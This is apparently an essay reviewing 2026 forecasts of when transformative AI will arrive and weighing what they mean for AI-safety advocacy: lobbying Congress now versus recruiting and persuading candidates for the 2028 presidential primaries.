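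In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI's performance on real work lagged the benchmarks by a constant factor of that size, the delay would be about a year and a half. A milestone due in late 2027 would then arrive in 2029, under a new president. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer.

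The biggest changes in forecasts followed METR's study of one company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a separate evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

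The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its AI timelines. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the acceleration they now inferred had less than a 4% chance.

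In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people have overreacted. He argues that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show that the resulting AI will quickly master all other fields, since it may need data from them that takes time to collect. Anthropic may also have sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments.

Tadepalli also doubts the speedups from AI that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, which were as high as 12 times. He calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times.

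In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between these two and collects other people's revised forecasts. Paul Christiano, who told Andrew Critch in 2021 that he preferred not to fight over power, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, by 2030.

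Much longer forecasts remain common. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts on a large panel gave a median date of 2050 for when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is usually defined as AI that can do most of what humans can.

| Forecast | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
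| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, via Mowshowitz | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median of 2050 |

Recent history is a reason to give the slowest forecasts less weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in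 mathematics in about 2054. Todd reports that it seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. But answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so forecasters could be badly wrong about it and still be right that AI will take longer to run a company or choose a research direction.

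Under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, the chance that AI arrives before 2029 would be roughly the 0.6 used in the example, which favors lobbying by 7.4 to 3.4. Someone who believes the expert panel might use chances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which favor election work by 4.2 to 3.0. For someone who gives both views equal weight, lobbying leads by 5.2 to 3.8. That ranking depends on invented values, but the example shows that she can decide without settling the argument about timelines.

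Political deadlines also come earlier than technical ones. If a law takes a year to pass and take effect, legislators need to start work by late 2026 to restrain an AI that arrives in late 2027. An executive order is faster, but someone still has to persuade the president to issue one.

### Turning toward the party in power

Some people in the movement changed their priorities in early 2025, after Trump's return to office and rapid AI progress. They thought many existing plans had assumed another Democratic administration, or at least one willing to regulate, and now saw a solid chance that AGI would arrive under Trump. Projects that needed several years seemed less useful to them, as did appeals to the American left, work on European rules and a national version of California's SB 1047.

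They proposed working more with the people who would be in charge. Some could take jobs in the administration or at AI companies, and others could draft policies that suited Trump's allies. They also wanted more effort to explain the danger to conservatives and the general public.

Events since then support only part of this advice. Republican votes decided the fight over state AI laws, and no national version of SB 1047 has passed. But Democratic-run California and New York enacted SB 53 and the RAISE Act within the same year, so anyone who had stopped working with the left would have missed the chance to influence the two most important laws.

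Advocates of this turn had warned against alienating Democrats, who might return to power before AI arrived. At the time, Democrats seemed to have about a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 20% chance of winning the Senate, and they won both. A group that had spent two years courting only Republicans would now have to introduce itself to the new committee chairs.

### Preparing for 2028

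A common response to uncertain timelines is to do the urgent work first, but this works badly for elections because their dates are fixed. The reasoning is that urgent work can't wait if AI arrives soon, and there will be time for everything else if it doesn't. That is sensible for many projects, such as writing a textbook on AI policy. But a group that focuses on Congress in 2027, discovers in 2028 that AI is still a few years away, and only then turns to the presidential race will find the primaries already under way.

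Richardson (2025), in *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics*, argued for starting even earlier. He was responding to the idea of running a presidential candidate whose main cause was preventing AI from killing everyone, which he thought unlikely to work but worth exploring. He assumed that transformative AI would arrive before 2033. His main point was that the first big test of political support should not be "the one time it has to work."

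Ordinary campaigners know who their supporters are, which messages persuade swing voters and how their opponents will attack them. Richardson thought the AI safety movement knew little of this and would have to learn it by campaigning, perhaps in the 2026 midterms. The movement did campaign in 2026, but it learned more about voters' dislike of data centers than about whether extinction risk would decide their vote for president.

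Herd (2026) makes the more detailed case in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*. He expects the public to become much more worried about AI as it takes jobs and causes accidents. By the general election, both nominees will probably sound cautious, so voters will have trouble telling who means it. He therefore thinks the real choice will come in the primaries, which will be open in both parties, and that 2027 is the time to find or convince candidates.

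Herd's argument depends on what a president can do without Congress. He thinks a sincerely worried president could slow AI development through executive orders and other powers, avoiding the need for 60 Senate votes, which has blocked so much else. As evidence, he points to the government's intervention in Anthropic's release of its Fable model in 2026. But a successor could cancel the orders, and a president with enough power to stop every AI company could also misuse it. Herd answers that the government will notice AI's importance anyway, which makes it more important to elect someone trustworthy.

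He also relies on his view that the most careful forecasts put much of the probability on AI arriving during the 2029–2033 presidential term. The 2028 election matters most if AI arrives then, but the November forecasts put a lower probability on that timing. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the important decisions may be made before the next president takes office.

Another reader thought AI would decide few primary votes, citing a poll in which a third of voters called the economy the most important issue and AI didn't make the list. Herd conceded that AI wasn't yet very salient, but pointed out how fast opinion had shifted just before the COVID-19 lockdowns. Navigator's October poll partly supports both views. It found AI about level with crime and taxes, but it let people choose five priorities, and a voter's fifth priority seldom decides her vote.

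Another reader feared that a candidate who talked about AI safety would use it to attack the other party and so make it partisan. Herd thought this was less likely in primaries, where candidates mainly attack members of their own party, but that advantage would last only until the general election. Herd also suggested directing more advocacy at conservatives to keep support balanced.

A third critic argued that working to elect a good leader in two years is strictly worse than acting now, for example by lobbying to make companies liable for harm their AI causes. In the worked example, election work does less good than lobbying if AI arrives before 2029, but more good if AI arrives later. The critic also treats the two kinds of work as more separate than they are.

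One commenter listed prediction-market odds for the 2028 presidential election. J.D. Vance led with a 22% chance of winning, followed by Marco Rubio and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez at 13% each, Jon Ossoff at 11% and Gavin Newsom at 9%. These five had a combined 68% chance, so an outsider whom safety advocates recruited now would be unlikely to win. Herd agreed that it made more sense to bring the arguments to viable candidates.

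Their views on AI leave plenty of room for persuasion. Ocasio-Cortez has proposed strict limits on data centers but, according to the commenter, calls AI a bubble. Rubio has said almost nothing about AI. Ossoff has pressed the White House to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make it harder to build an AI-designed bioweapon.

Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027* and expects AI to be very important, but has tended to dismiss safety concerns. Time spent trying to change his mind would serve as lobbying if transformative AI arrives in 2027, and as preparation for the 2028 election if it arrives in 2030.
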